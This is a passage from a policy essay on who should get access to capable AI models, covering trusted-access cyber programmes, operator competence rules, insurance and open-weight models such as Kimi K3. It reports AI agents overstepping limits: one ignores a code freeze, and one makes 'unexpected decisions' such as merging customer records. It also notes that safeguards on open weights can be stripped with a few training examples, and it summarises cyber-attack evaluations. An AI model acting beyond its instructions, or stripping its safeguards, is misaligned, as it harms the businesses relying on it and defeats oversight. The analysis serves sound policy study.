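The third row is the most troublesome. Anthropic could not establish its customers' nationality quickly, even though governments issue passports and nationality rarely changes. No equivalent document certifies skill with agents, and a shop can lose its only trained employee at any time. The six-month limit in the sample condition is a compromise, because a shorter period would catch more of these changes but also annoy more of the careful firms, which might then look for a supplier that asks fewer questions.

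Officials could not examine each operator themselves. The June order required Anthropic to apply for individual licences, but the company had just released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Reviewing applications from even 50,000 small firms, at an hour each, would keep nearly 30 officials busy for a year. The government would have to license the supplier once and let it apply the condition to its customers. The government would then depend on a company that earns money from each customer it approves, so officials would need to inspect a sample of the drills.

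The wording would also have to let suppliers teach people to use the model. Under arms export rules, teaching a foreigner to use a weapon already counts as an export. If a model is controlled technology, the information someone needs to use it might be controlled too, since the definition of technology covers information for "use". A supplier that showed the owner in Leeds how to restrict her agent could then need a licence to do so. A sensible condition would exempt instruction in setting up, supervising and stopping the agent, but not in using it to break into other people's computers.

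Even a well-drafted condition would have weak legal support and cover the wrong group of people. The regulation behind the June order concerns foreign military intelligence, so a shopkeeper's clumsiness is not grounds for invoking it. More fundamentally, export law applies only to exports. It could require the shop in Leeds to practise restoring its backup every six months, but it could not require this of the shop in Ohio, which has the same agent and equally untrained staff and could still merge all 1,400 records.

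## Does anyone test whether AI users are competent?

Hardly anyone does. AI companies check the identity and plans of customers who want their most dangerous models, but few of their programmes require evidence of skill. From December 2027, European law will require some operators to put competent people in charge of AI, but it does not set an exam. By comparison, American nuclear reactor operators must pass a practical test every year.

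### Who gets the restricted models?

An AI model that finds flaws in software can help a company fix its systems or a criminal break into them. AI companies therefore run trusted access programmes, which give approved users a restricted model or relax the safeguards on an ordinary one.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how approval changes what a user can get from the model. If an ordinary user asks for code that exploits a published flaw, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers something safer, such as a scanner for affected software. For an approved defender, the same model writes the code but won't use it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, will also use the code against a live server.

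Anthropic's first programme of this kind was for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. About 150 more organisations joined in June, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the software of any of these new members could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement doesn't specify.

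Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access that the company introduced in October 2026. Defense Access is for security teams, operators of critical infrastructure and individual researchers. Red Team Access is for organisations that look for weaknesses by attacking systems with the owner's permission. Specialized Access covers the same work on systems such as power grids and flight software, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant. Glasswing's members moved into this top tier without new approval for current models.

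OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks. The table sorts the published criteria by what they test.

| Programme | Identity | Intent | Importance to defence | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | No published test | Defensive work | The main criterion | Unspecified security requirements |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Photo ID or business registration | Description of the security work | Not required | Account security only |
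| Anthropic, Red Team Access | As above, plus background checks on staff | Owner's permission for each test | Not required | Certificates, published work, accreditation or test reports |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | As above | Authority to test such systems | Systems that many people depend on | No separate skill test published |
| OpenAI, Daybreak | Identity checks, stronger for Red | Intended use | Ability to strengthen security more widely | OpenAI may ask about "cybersecurity capabilities" |

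Only Red Team Access clearly asks applicants to prove their skill. A company's own testing team can submit certificates, conference talks or a redacted test report. A testing firm can submit a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. OpenAI publishes no minimum for the capabilities it asks about. Anthropic also lists reasons it might refuse an organisation, such as doubts about its identity, a risk of diversion, or customers in the military or intelligence services. Inexperience isn't on the list, although the higher tiers require more evidence.

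The account security rules provide a little indirect evidence of competence. An applicant for Defense Access must confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. An organisation that does both is probably more careful than average. But the rules are meant to prevent account theft, and an operator who follows them can still run an agent on the wrong database.

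Even the certificates test only some of the relevant skills. The OSCP, which Anthropic accepts, requires candidates to break into a set of machines in about 24 hours. Passing shows that they can attack systems, but it doesn't show that they can keep an AI agent inside its test. Irregular's staff, who specialize in testing models' hacking skills, would presumably have passed such a check before their misconfigured tests let models into real companies' systems.

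Anthropic has one rule that addresses this problem. Applicants for the two higher tiers must have "outbound network controls", which limit what their machines can reach on the internet. Such controls would have helped in the 2026 test failures. But Anthropic only asks applicants to attest that the controls exist, and Anthropic was wrong about its own test machines.

### When the government picks the customers

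In June 2026 the US government became involved in choosing customers. Voluntary reviews under President Trump's order of 2 June gave agencies up to 30 days with a model before its release. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to roughly 20 customers approved by the administration, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The order mentioned nothing like a customer list, and Quartz (2026) noted that the arrangement went beyond the order.

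OpenAI complied but objected in public, writing that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the arrangement wasn't sustainable. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was still working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

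OpenAI wants to sell its models, but its argument is good. A hospital that isn't on the list can't use the model to find its own weaknesses, and an attacker may find them with another tool. But a company that picks its own customers has interests too. Amazon and Google, two of Glasswing's launch partners, both invest in Anthropic, though they also maintain software that much of the world uses. The government may know things about a foreign buyer that an AI company doesn't. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, made the more basic complaint that officials were choosing company by company without a law or a process.

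By July the government's role had grown. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cited two unnamed people who said the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models from both companies. A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve private companies' AI releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, pointed out that officials called participation voluntary while CNBC's sources disagreed. Both could be right in a sense, because the June directive may still put pressure on a company that is free to refuse.

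Companies outside the government's "trusted partner" programme wanted to join but did not understand its entry requirements, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported in September that large companies had seen the government's rules for reviewing models but most open-source developers had not. The rules were still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asked which models they covered and whether they stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

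Keeping selection criteria secret weakens firms' incentive to become more competent. If a programme announces that applicants need two certified testers, a firm that has one can train another. But a firm that doesn't know why it was left off a list can't improve its chances by becoming safer, so it may lobby instead. OpenAI's programme has a milder version of this problem, because OpenAI tells individuals who fail verification that its support staff can neither overturn the decision nor give details of the checks.

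### The organisations that need help most

In June 2025, before either company had opened these programmes, policy researchers proposed a scheme that did take competence into account. A developer would first assess how dangerous a model's hacking abilities were. It would then rate possible users on their ability to use the model securely and on how much other people depend on them. The combination would determine which of three policies to follow:

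- Promote access. The developer shares a lower-risk model widely and may subsidise defenders to adopt it.
- Manage access. The developer gives a medium-risk model to vetted users and limits what each of them can do with it.
- Deny by default. The developer keeps a high-risk model for very few users. A government or developer might run the model itself, attack a power company's systems with permission, and give the company a report.

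Under this scheme, a more capable model generally calls for a more capable user. That makes sense for a bank with a large security department, but a small water utility or rural hospital may have two technicians and no security specialist. Many people depend on these organisations, and they need protection the most, yet the scheme would keep the strongest tools away from them.

Giving them the tools alone might not help much. By June 2026, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and fixing them. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Microsoft can assign hundreds of engineers to a list of new flaws, but a hospital with two technicians would have a longer list and no extra staff to work through it.

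Woodward and Rogoyski also note that the AI-assisted attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords, missing updates and services that anyone on the internet could reach. A small hospital would probably gain more from spending two weeks fixing these weaknesses than from having the best flaw-finding model.

But refusing access doesn't remove the flaws. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Attackers could get such a model before a hospital is competent enough to be given one.

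Free use of a model solves only part of this. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source software developers. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that the fund takes the form of credits for using Claude. Credits make sense for developers whose software many hospitals use, since one repair can protect all of them, but they don't pay a hospital technician to install repairs at night, when the wards can spare the computers.

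Someone else could also operate the model on the customer's behalf. Anthropic accepts applications from security firms that want to use its models on their customers' systems. The firm's staff must run the model and review its output, and the customer receives only finished work, such as a report or corrected code. The customer then doesn't need to know how to supervise an AI agent, but it still needs someone to install the corrected code and notice if equipment such as pumps stops working.

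### What European law requires

The EU AI Act has two provisions on competence, and the weaker one, Article 4, applies to far more firms. It covers any organisation that provides AI systems or uses them professionally, and it has applied since 2 February 2025. The original version required firms to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. Under the 2026 amendments, firms must support their staff's learning but don't have to guarantee that staff reach a particular level. Article 4 requires no examination or certificate, and the act's list of fines doesn't include it, although member states can set their own penalties.

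Article 26 is stricter, requiring deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk. The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, it is the lower of the two.

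The mention of authority is valuable, as OpenAI's failure to stop its tests in May showed. A technician who fully understands a problem but must wait for a manager's permission to stop the machine is a weak safeguard.

Article 26 is not yet in force for anyone. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed it.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Providers and professional users of any AI system | Since 2 February 2025, in a softer form since the 2026 amendments |
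| Article 26, listed high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Professional users | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26, AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | Professional users | From 2 August 2028 |

Many systems already on the market by those dates will stay exempt until their design changes significantly.

The definition of "high-risk" also leaves out some operators who could do a lot of damage. A bicycle shop in Dublin whose agent merges customer records would have only the softened Article 4 duty, because managing customer records isn't a listed use. Safety components in the water supply are listed, but the act's introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A water utility's agent that looks for security flaws would probably fall outside Article 26 too, even if a mistake could shut down the pumps.

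The employer decides which of the operators covered by Article 26 are competent. A regulator can disagree, but is most likely to review that decision after something has gone wrong.

### How the United States examines reactor operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires everyone who operates the controls of a commercial reactor, except supervised trainees, to hold a personal NRC licence, so the employer alone can't decide who is competent. Candidates take a written exam and an operating test. Part of the operating test takes place in a control-room simulator, where examiners can stage a pump failure or a leak and watch how the candidate responds.

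The licence lasts six years and is valid only for a named plant. The plant retests its operators every year on practical work and at least every two years in writing, and NRC inspectors check how it does this. To keep the licence active, operators must also work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter.

| | Reactor operator | Article 26 of the EU AI Act | Anthropic's Red Team Access |
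|---|---|---|---|
| What someone examines | Knowledge, and performance in simulated emergencies | Nothing specified | Evidence of past work or qualifications |
| Who examines it | The NRC at first, then the plant under NRC inspection | The employer | Anthropic |
| How often | Every year for practical work | No fixed interval | No published retest |

The simulator is the part most worth copying. The Patriot crews' training showed that people can do well in routine drills and still fail when the machine is wrong. An AI supplier could build a practice version of its agent that sometimes makes a bad merge or ignores an instruction, to test whether the operator notices and stops it. This would cost far less than simulating a reactor, since the agent already runs on a computer.

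Licensing everyone would be much harder. The United States has fewer than 100 commercial power reactors, and their control rooms change slowly. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced hacking tools for defence. If each took two days to examine, examining 200,000 of them would occupy about 1,800 full-time examiners for a year.

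A reactor operator who moves to another plant has to qualify for that plant's licence, because the controls and the failures are different. AI models change much faster than control rooms. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in less than five months, so requiring a new examination for each version would be impractical. A sensible compromise is to test skills that carry over between models, such as cutting off access and restoring a backup, and to retest when a new model can do something substantially more dangerous.

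### Can lawsuits and insurers do the job instead?

Liability does not require 1,800 examiners. If operators have to pay for the damage they cause, they have a reason to become competent or hire somebody who is. Courts can apply liability to AI without new legislation. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

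The threat of liability works poorly on a firm that can't pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small firm has $100,000 in assets and runs an agent with a 2% chance each year of causing $1 million of damage to other people. A yearly drill costs $2,000 and cuts the chance to 1%. The drill prevents $10,000 of expected damage a year, five times its cost. But because the firm can't lose more than its $100,000, the drill reduces its own expected loss by only $1,000 a year, so the firm will rationally skip the drill.

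Insurance can correct this. An insurer that covers the whole $1 million would save $10,000 a year if the firm ran the drill, so it could take $5,000 off the premium and both would gain. Insurers also ask about precautions before an accident, which helps owners who don't know what precautions exist. Cyber insurers already ask about backups and multi-factor authentication, and they could easily add a question about who can stop the AI agent.

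Forms are useful only if the answers are accurate, though. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy after a ransomware attack. It said the customer, an electronics manufacturer, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication on its application. The customer agreed to give up the policy. Travelers had asked about the right precaution, but nobody checked the answer until after the attack.

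Some insurers may prefer not to cover AI accidents at all. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that excludes AI accidents has no reason to ask whether a customer can prevent them.

Suing the supplier is no easy substitute either. New EU rules on defective products will cover software, including AI, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026, but they compensate only individuals and don't cover data used for professional purposes. A shop that lost its customer database would have to rely on its contract with the supplier, which may well limit what the supplier owes.

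### A water utility applies for a flaw-finding agent

A hypothetical American water utility serves 12,000 households and has two IT technicians. It wants an AI agent to look for flaws in its billing system and in the software that controls its pumps. Under Anthropic's current rules it would probably apply for Defense Access, which the company says suits most operators of critical infrastructure. The utility would prove who it is, describe its security work and confirm how it protects its accounts. Anthropic aims to reply within two days.

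It could pass, and nothing in that process would reveal that the agent's computer shares a network with the pumps, or that the technician who understands the pump software is about to retire. A competence check would have to cover such things and rely on evidence that is hard to fake.

| Question | Good evidence | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent reach live pumps? | An examiner tries to connect from the agent's computer and fails | A network diagram |
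| Would anyone notice if it went beyond its task? | The examiner plants an odd action in the logs, and staff report it within a day | A promise to keep logs |
| Can the utility fix what the agent finds? | The dates of its last ten serious repairs | A written repair policy |
| Who can stop the agent? | A named person and a deputy each stop it in an unannounced drill | A name on a form |

The utility would most likely struggle with the third question. Suppose the agent finds 120 real flaws in its first week and the technicians can repair six a month. Repairing them all would take 20 months, and until then anyone who stole the list could use it to break into the water supply. The examiner could approve the agent on condition that it reports only the six most dangerous flaws each month. Many of the flaws will be in software that the utility bought and can't change, so the utility also needs a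 contact at each manufacturer who will accept a report and send a fix.

As a rough guess, the check would cost $16,000 in the first year, or about $1.33 per household. That includes $8,000 for a separate test network, $5,000 for ten days of the technicians' time, and $3,000 for two days of an outside examiner. Repeating the check might cost $3,500 a year. A village utility with 500 households would need much the same test network and examiner, so it would pay $32 per household in the first year.

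At that price, people will look for shortcuts. A consultant could sell every utility in the state the same 40-page security plan, changing only the name on the cover. The examiner could warn staff before drills that are supposed to be unannounced, because a failure means more paperwork for everyone. A regulator should be suspicious if nobody ever fails. It can make cheating harder by choosing the examiner itself, rather than letting the AI company choose, and by occasionally repeating a drill.

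An honest check could still shut out small organisations. Anthropic's Red Team tier does this even though the company tries to avoid it. An in-house team can prove that its employer has a sound security programme with, for example, a recognised security certificate or a scheme that has paid people for reporting flaws for at least a year. Large firms can meet these requirements more easily. Anthropic offers small testing firms another way in, but it requires at least two certified testers, so a tester who works alone can't get into that tier, however skilled. Large firms may not mind such rules, since they can spread the cost over more customers.

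Utilities could lower the barrier by sharing the work. If 40 utilities each paid $16,000, the total would be $640,000. If they instead hired one security firm to run the agent for all of them, an examiner could spend far longer checking that firm's isolation, logging and emergency drills for a fraction of the money. Each utility would still have to show that it can install repairs and stop the firm's work if the water pressure drops. The firm's mistakes would also affect 40 towns instead of one, so it should try each repair at one utility before sending it to the rest.

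## What can be controlled once a model's weights are public?

A competence check works only if somebody can refuse an operator who fails it. The supplier of a hosted model can do that, but a developer that publishes its model's weights permanently loses that ability. The main recent example is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026 and released for download soon afterwards. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored in about four bits each. The weights therefore total roughly 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes about three hours to copy over a fast office connection.

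The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a model's weights are public, its developer permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control access, and withdraw the model. Some of these powers pass to whoever runs a copy of the model.

| Power | Moonshot's own service | Another company hosts the model | The operator runs a private copy |
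|---|---|---|---|
| Log requests | Moonshot | The hosting company | Only the operator |
| Update safeguards | Moonshot | The hosting company | The operator, if it knows how |
| Restrict or end a user's access | Moonshot | The hosting company | Nobody outside |
| Recall a faulty version | Moonshot | The hosting company | Nobody outside |

Suppose Moonshot discovers that the model tends to treat customers with the same surname and postcode as duplicates. The company can correct its own service that evening and write to the hosting companies it knows about. But it has no list of the firms running private copies, so those firms will keep the fault until they hear about it on their own and install a new version.

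### What the British and American institutes found

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, the model starts with a foothold in a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Another test, ExploitBench, gives the model 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code and measures how far it gets towards exploiting each one.

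| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts |
| Flaws exploited to run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 was therefore well behind the leaders but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the best open model, which reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

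The comparison has several weaknesses. The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the table suggests. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its builders had deliberately left open. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. But an attacker doesn't need a reliable model if retries are cheap, and UK AISI estimated that a full run with GLM-5.2 cost $46. If the true rate were one in ten, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

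All of this concerns a model that someone told to attack, so it doesn't show how often Kimi K3 would destroy a customer database while trying to help.

### A warning that few shopkeepers will read

Moonshot's own announcement is more informative about accidents. Under "Excessive proactiveness", Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when it meets a minor problem or an ambiguous request. The company attributes this to training on long, difficult tasks, and recommends putting more explicit limits in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each job) or in a file of instructions for agents.

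Moonshot deserves credit for publishing this warning, and a software engineer would know how to act on it. The owner of the bicycle shop probably wouldn't see it, because it comes at the end of a long technical post. If she did, she might add "do not do anything I haven't asked for" to the agent's instructions. But she has asked the agent to tidy up the customer list, and the agent may interpret that as a request to merge 1,400 records. To write a useful limit, she would have to foresee which requests are ambiguous, and people who can do that are the least likely to need the warning.

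A written limit is just an instruction that the model can ignore, like Jason Lemkin's code freeze. An account without permission to merge records would prevent a merge even if the model ignored the prompt. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Moonshot's warning as evidence that much of the danger lies in how people deploy a model, and they are surely right about this fault.

The same post also warns that Kimi K3's output may become "highly unstable" if a user switches to it from another model mid-session. If a small firm's usual model becomes unavailable, as Claude Fable 5 did one Friday afternoon in June, an automatic fallback to Kimi K3 could trigger this fault.

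### Who runs these models?

Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more specialised chips, which would cost about $3,000 a day at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. If the bicycle shop's agent answers 200 emails a day, each using 5,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and 500 of output, it would cost about $4.50 a day at Moonshot's list price. Small firms will therefore rent access to this model, and only large organisations will run it themselves.

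The American companies known to use Chinese open models are large too. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) reported in November that such models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States, and one assistant built on them handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, so developers' sales records would not have shown what they were using.

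The chairmen are worried about China rather than the companies' competence. They compare the models to the Huawei network equipment that rural phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. They warn that removing the models later would take years and cost billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The comparison is imperfect because replacing a model doesn't require physical work on radio masts, and because Airbnb has engineers who can test what they install.

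Tracking matters more for firms further down the chain. The House China Select Committee said that Composer 2, a model in the coding tool Cursor, was reportedly built on one of Moonshot's open models. A developer who uses Cursor may never learn this, and would then have no reason to look up Moonshot's warnings. The bicycle shop owner is one step further away if her support software was written with such a tool or contains such a model.

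### RAND's model of how controls fail

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for RAND, models attempts to keep a dangerous AI capability away from people whom a government doesn't trust. The argument runs as follows:

1. Once one developer has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it gets cheaper as chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads.
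2. Each actor compares what the capability is worth to it with what it costs to acquire. As the cost falls, more actors find it worth having.
3. The authorities are prepared to tolerate only so much access, so the gap between demand and permitted access widens.
4. They have to watch, deter or stop everyone in that gap, which costs more as the gap grows.
5. The controls fail when enforcement costs more than the authorities can sustain.

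Controls can therefore weaken quickly even if nobody changes the policy. In an example with invented numbers, the authorities tolerate 20 actors, enforcement costs $5 million a year for each additional actor, and the budget is $500 million. The cost of the capability halves every six months, and each halving doubles the number of actors who want it.

| Months | Actors who want it | Beyond the tolerated 20 | Yearly enforcement cost |
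|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5 | $25 million |
| 6 | 50 | 30 | $150 million |
| 12 | 100 | 80 | $400 million |
| 18 | 200 | 180 | $900 million |

The money runs out after about 14 months. An export control that doubled the cost of acquisition would delay that by six months, and halving the cost of enforcement would delay it by about five months.

Sytsma says that failure requires three conditions at once, and that policy can influence two of them. RAND's summary of the study doesn't list the conditions, but the steps it describes suggest that acquisition has to keep getting cheaper, demand has to outgrow the access that the authorities tolerate, and the cost of enforcement has to outgrow their budgets. If that reading is right, policy can do little about falling acquisition costs, because engineers all over the world contribute to the decline, but policymakers can slow the growth in demand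 by making a capability harder to get. They can also look for kinds of enforcement that don't cost much more as the number of people to watch grows.

Once a model's weights are public, an operator can skip most of these steps and get that model for the price of a download and some computing time.

### How many months does a restriction buy?

UK AISI has measured how long open models take to match closed ones at hacking. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had narrowed to 4 to 7 months by mid-2026. The open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from 4 months earlier on short tasks, and one from nearly 7 months earlier on a longer network attack.

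The rate at which costs fall gives a rough estimate of how long a control can delay access to a capability. If the cost halves every *h* months, a control that multiplies it by *k* delays access by *h* × log₂(*k*) months. The cost of training a model like GPT-3 fell tenfold in two years, halving about every seven months. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Stanford figures showing that the cost of running a model of GPT-3.5's standard fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, which means it halved in less than three months on average. At these rates, a control that doubled costs would delay access by about three to seven months.

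A reasonable estimate is that open models match a closed model's hacking ability four to seven months after its release. By that estimate, the June order on Fable 5, had it stayed in force, would have lost its effect between October 2026 and January 2027. The lag could be longer for the most advanced skills, since closed models improved sharply in April 2026 and Kimi K3 was still well short of the strongest ones in July. UK AISI also warns that its results cover only hacking.

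For office work, the gap is probably shorter. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but beat the other models Moonshot tested, including GPT-5.5, which was about three months old. These are the developer's own results, but answering email and merging records resemble this kind of test more than they resemble breaking into a network. A restriction might therefore keep a capable office agent from an unprepared operator for only about three months.

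A few months can be valuable if defenders use them. In four to seven months, the water utility whose two technicians can repair six flaws a month would fix between 24 and 42 of its 120 flaws. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models early access as helping defenders only if they finish installing their protection before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the public release. In the paper's baseline, which is illustrative and not estimated from data, sophisticated attackers need 12.6 months on average to find a substitute. With a six-month head start, a defender that takes six months on average to install its protection finishes in time in about 52% of cases, compared with about 18% for a defender that takes two years.

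Commey argues more broadly that a restriction delays only those who can't get the capability some other way. Spies and organised criminals can steal a model, copy its behaviour through an intermediary, or use a foreign one, while a rural hospital has to wait. In the baseline, 61% of sophisticated attackers have a substitute after a year, compared with 50% of ordinary defenders. Publishing the model at that point would help more defenders than sophisticated attackers. It would also help casual attackers, most of whom had no substitute, and nobody could undo the release. Each of the four release policies Commey compares is best under some set of assumptions. The calculation does not count accidents separately. Doing so would weaken the case for wide release, because more operators make more mistakes.

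### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to stop software from crossing borders. For much of the 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition, so Netscape had to limit the foreign version of its browser to 40-bit keys, while Americans could have 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez took eight days to find one by trying possible values on idle workstations.

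Phil Zimmermann released the strong encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad despite US export controls. The government investigated him for three years and brought no charges. The controls did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters later published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages to rebuild the program legally. In 2000 the government dropped most of its controls on consumer encryption products.

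The controls mostly affected ordinary users abroad, who got whatever encryption their browser came with, while a foreign criminal who wanted strong encryption could find PGP. The weak keys also outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted them and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them, so a rule aimed at misuse had left ordinary web users exposed to attack.

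AI weights differ from PGP in two ways that favour control. One programmer could write PGP from published mathematics, but very few organisations can train a model like Kimi K3. PGP also ran on a home computer, while Kimi K3 runs on 64 specialised chips. These differences help a government influence developers before release, or the companies that own the chips afterwards, but they don't help it retrieve weights that are already public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Just Security, a law and policy site, expects controls on open models to be porous and favours deciding how to release each model according to its risks.

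A review before release is the last chance to do that. But the US government's voluntary reviews appear not to cover open models, partly because of a campaign led by the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Tech Policy Press. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that China was considering restricting exports of its own AI technology, including open weights.

### The case for publishing weights

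Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative moves the risk somewhere less visible. People who can't get a model through an official channel turn to an unapproved one or to a supplier in a country with weaker rules. Many countries have no good official channel. Only 39 host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. A ministry elsewhere must send its citizens' data abroad or run a small open model on its own servers.

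The argument about dependence is strong, but the evidence for displacement is weaker. Gomes cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. Those tools are mostly hosted services, whose suppliers can still log and filter requests. The survey shows that people get around bans, but not that they end up running private models. Gomes also cites the smuggling of at least $160 million of restricted chips, which shows how badly some buyers wanted them.

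Gomes would prefer to keep weights open and put the controls in the hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running. This might expose a large secret operation, but it would do less about someone removing a model's safeguards, which takes a few dozen training examples and a few minutes. Older chips would lack the feature, and chips can't establish whether two users with the same name are the same person.

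Public weights make it easier to check a developer's claims. UK AISI says that some safety research requires access to the weights. The two institutes ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot was hosting it. That limit ended for everyone once the weights were released. Researchers with access may still not find every fault, and the House chairmen warn that Chinese models may differ in ways ordinary evaluations miss.

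Published weights also don't change, so a firm with its own copy can keep using a version whose weaknesses its staff know. A government can't switch that copy off either. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, and a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, interprets these releases as a deliberate response. The timing may well have been deliberate, but a city can't build an AI model in two days, so the wish for independence must predate the order.

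For a competent operator, these are good reasons to prefer open weights. An unprepared one would also have to take over the supplier's work.

### Hosting companies and download sites

Because Kimi K3 is so expensive to run, hosting companies are the best remaining place to supervise its use. But if one host pauses an agent that is merging records suspiciously fast, the customer can move to another host that serves the same model. A minimum standard shared by hosts would prevent this kind of switching better than one careful company could.

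The American government was reportedly considering a blunter executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Lawfare also reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations had signed a letter opposing broad restrictions. Making companies liable for hosting any Chinese model would push them to drop these models, and some of their customers would then find a host abroad. If companies were liable only for hosting a model carelessly, they would have a reason to add backups and limits, and the rule would apply just as well to American models.

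This leverage exists only for large models. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already run smaller models on consumer hardware. Sorting a shop's email may not need a large one. As small models improve, more operators will have no host to supervise them.

Download sites have less power. Hugging Face carries more than two million public models and can remove any of them, but people who have already downloaded a model keep their copies. A site can still influence what people download next. It could show Moonshot's warning about unexpected decisions at the top of the model's page, rather than leaving it at the end of a launch post, and it could direct visitors to the corrected version of a faulty model. These changes would reach the engineer who builds the shop's support software, even if they don't reach the shop itself.

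### Safeguards that honest users leave alone

Much of the argument about open weights concerns safeguards that an attacker can remove. This is a serious problem for preventing misuse, but it matters much less for preventing accidents. The owner of the bicycle shop has no wish to retrain her model and wouldn't know how, so a default safeguard might protect her for years even if a criminal could remove it in minutes.

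The most useful defaults, such as read-only access and automatic backups, are in the software that passes the model's commands to the database. They work whether the model is Kimi K3 or Claude, even if it has misunderstood the operator. The publishers of popular agent programs could agree on such settings without anyone's permission, and a hosting company could require them.

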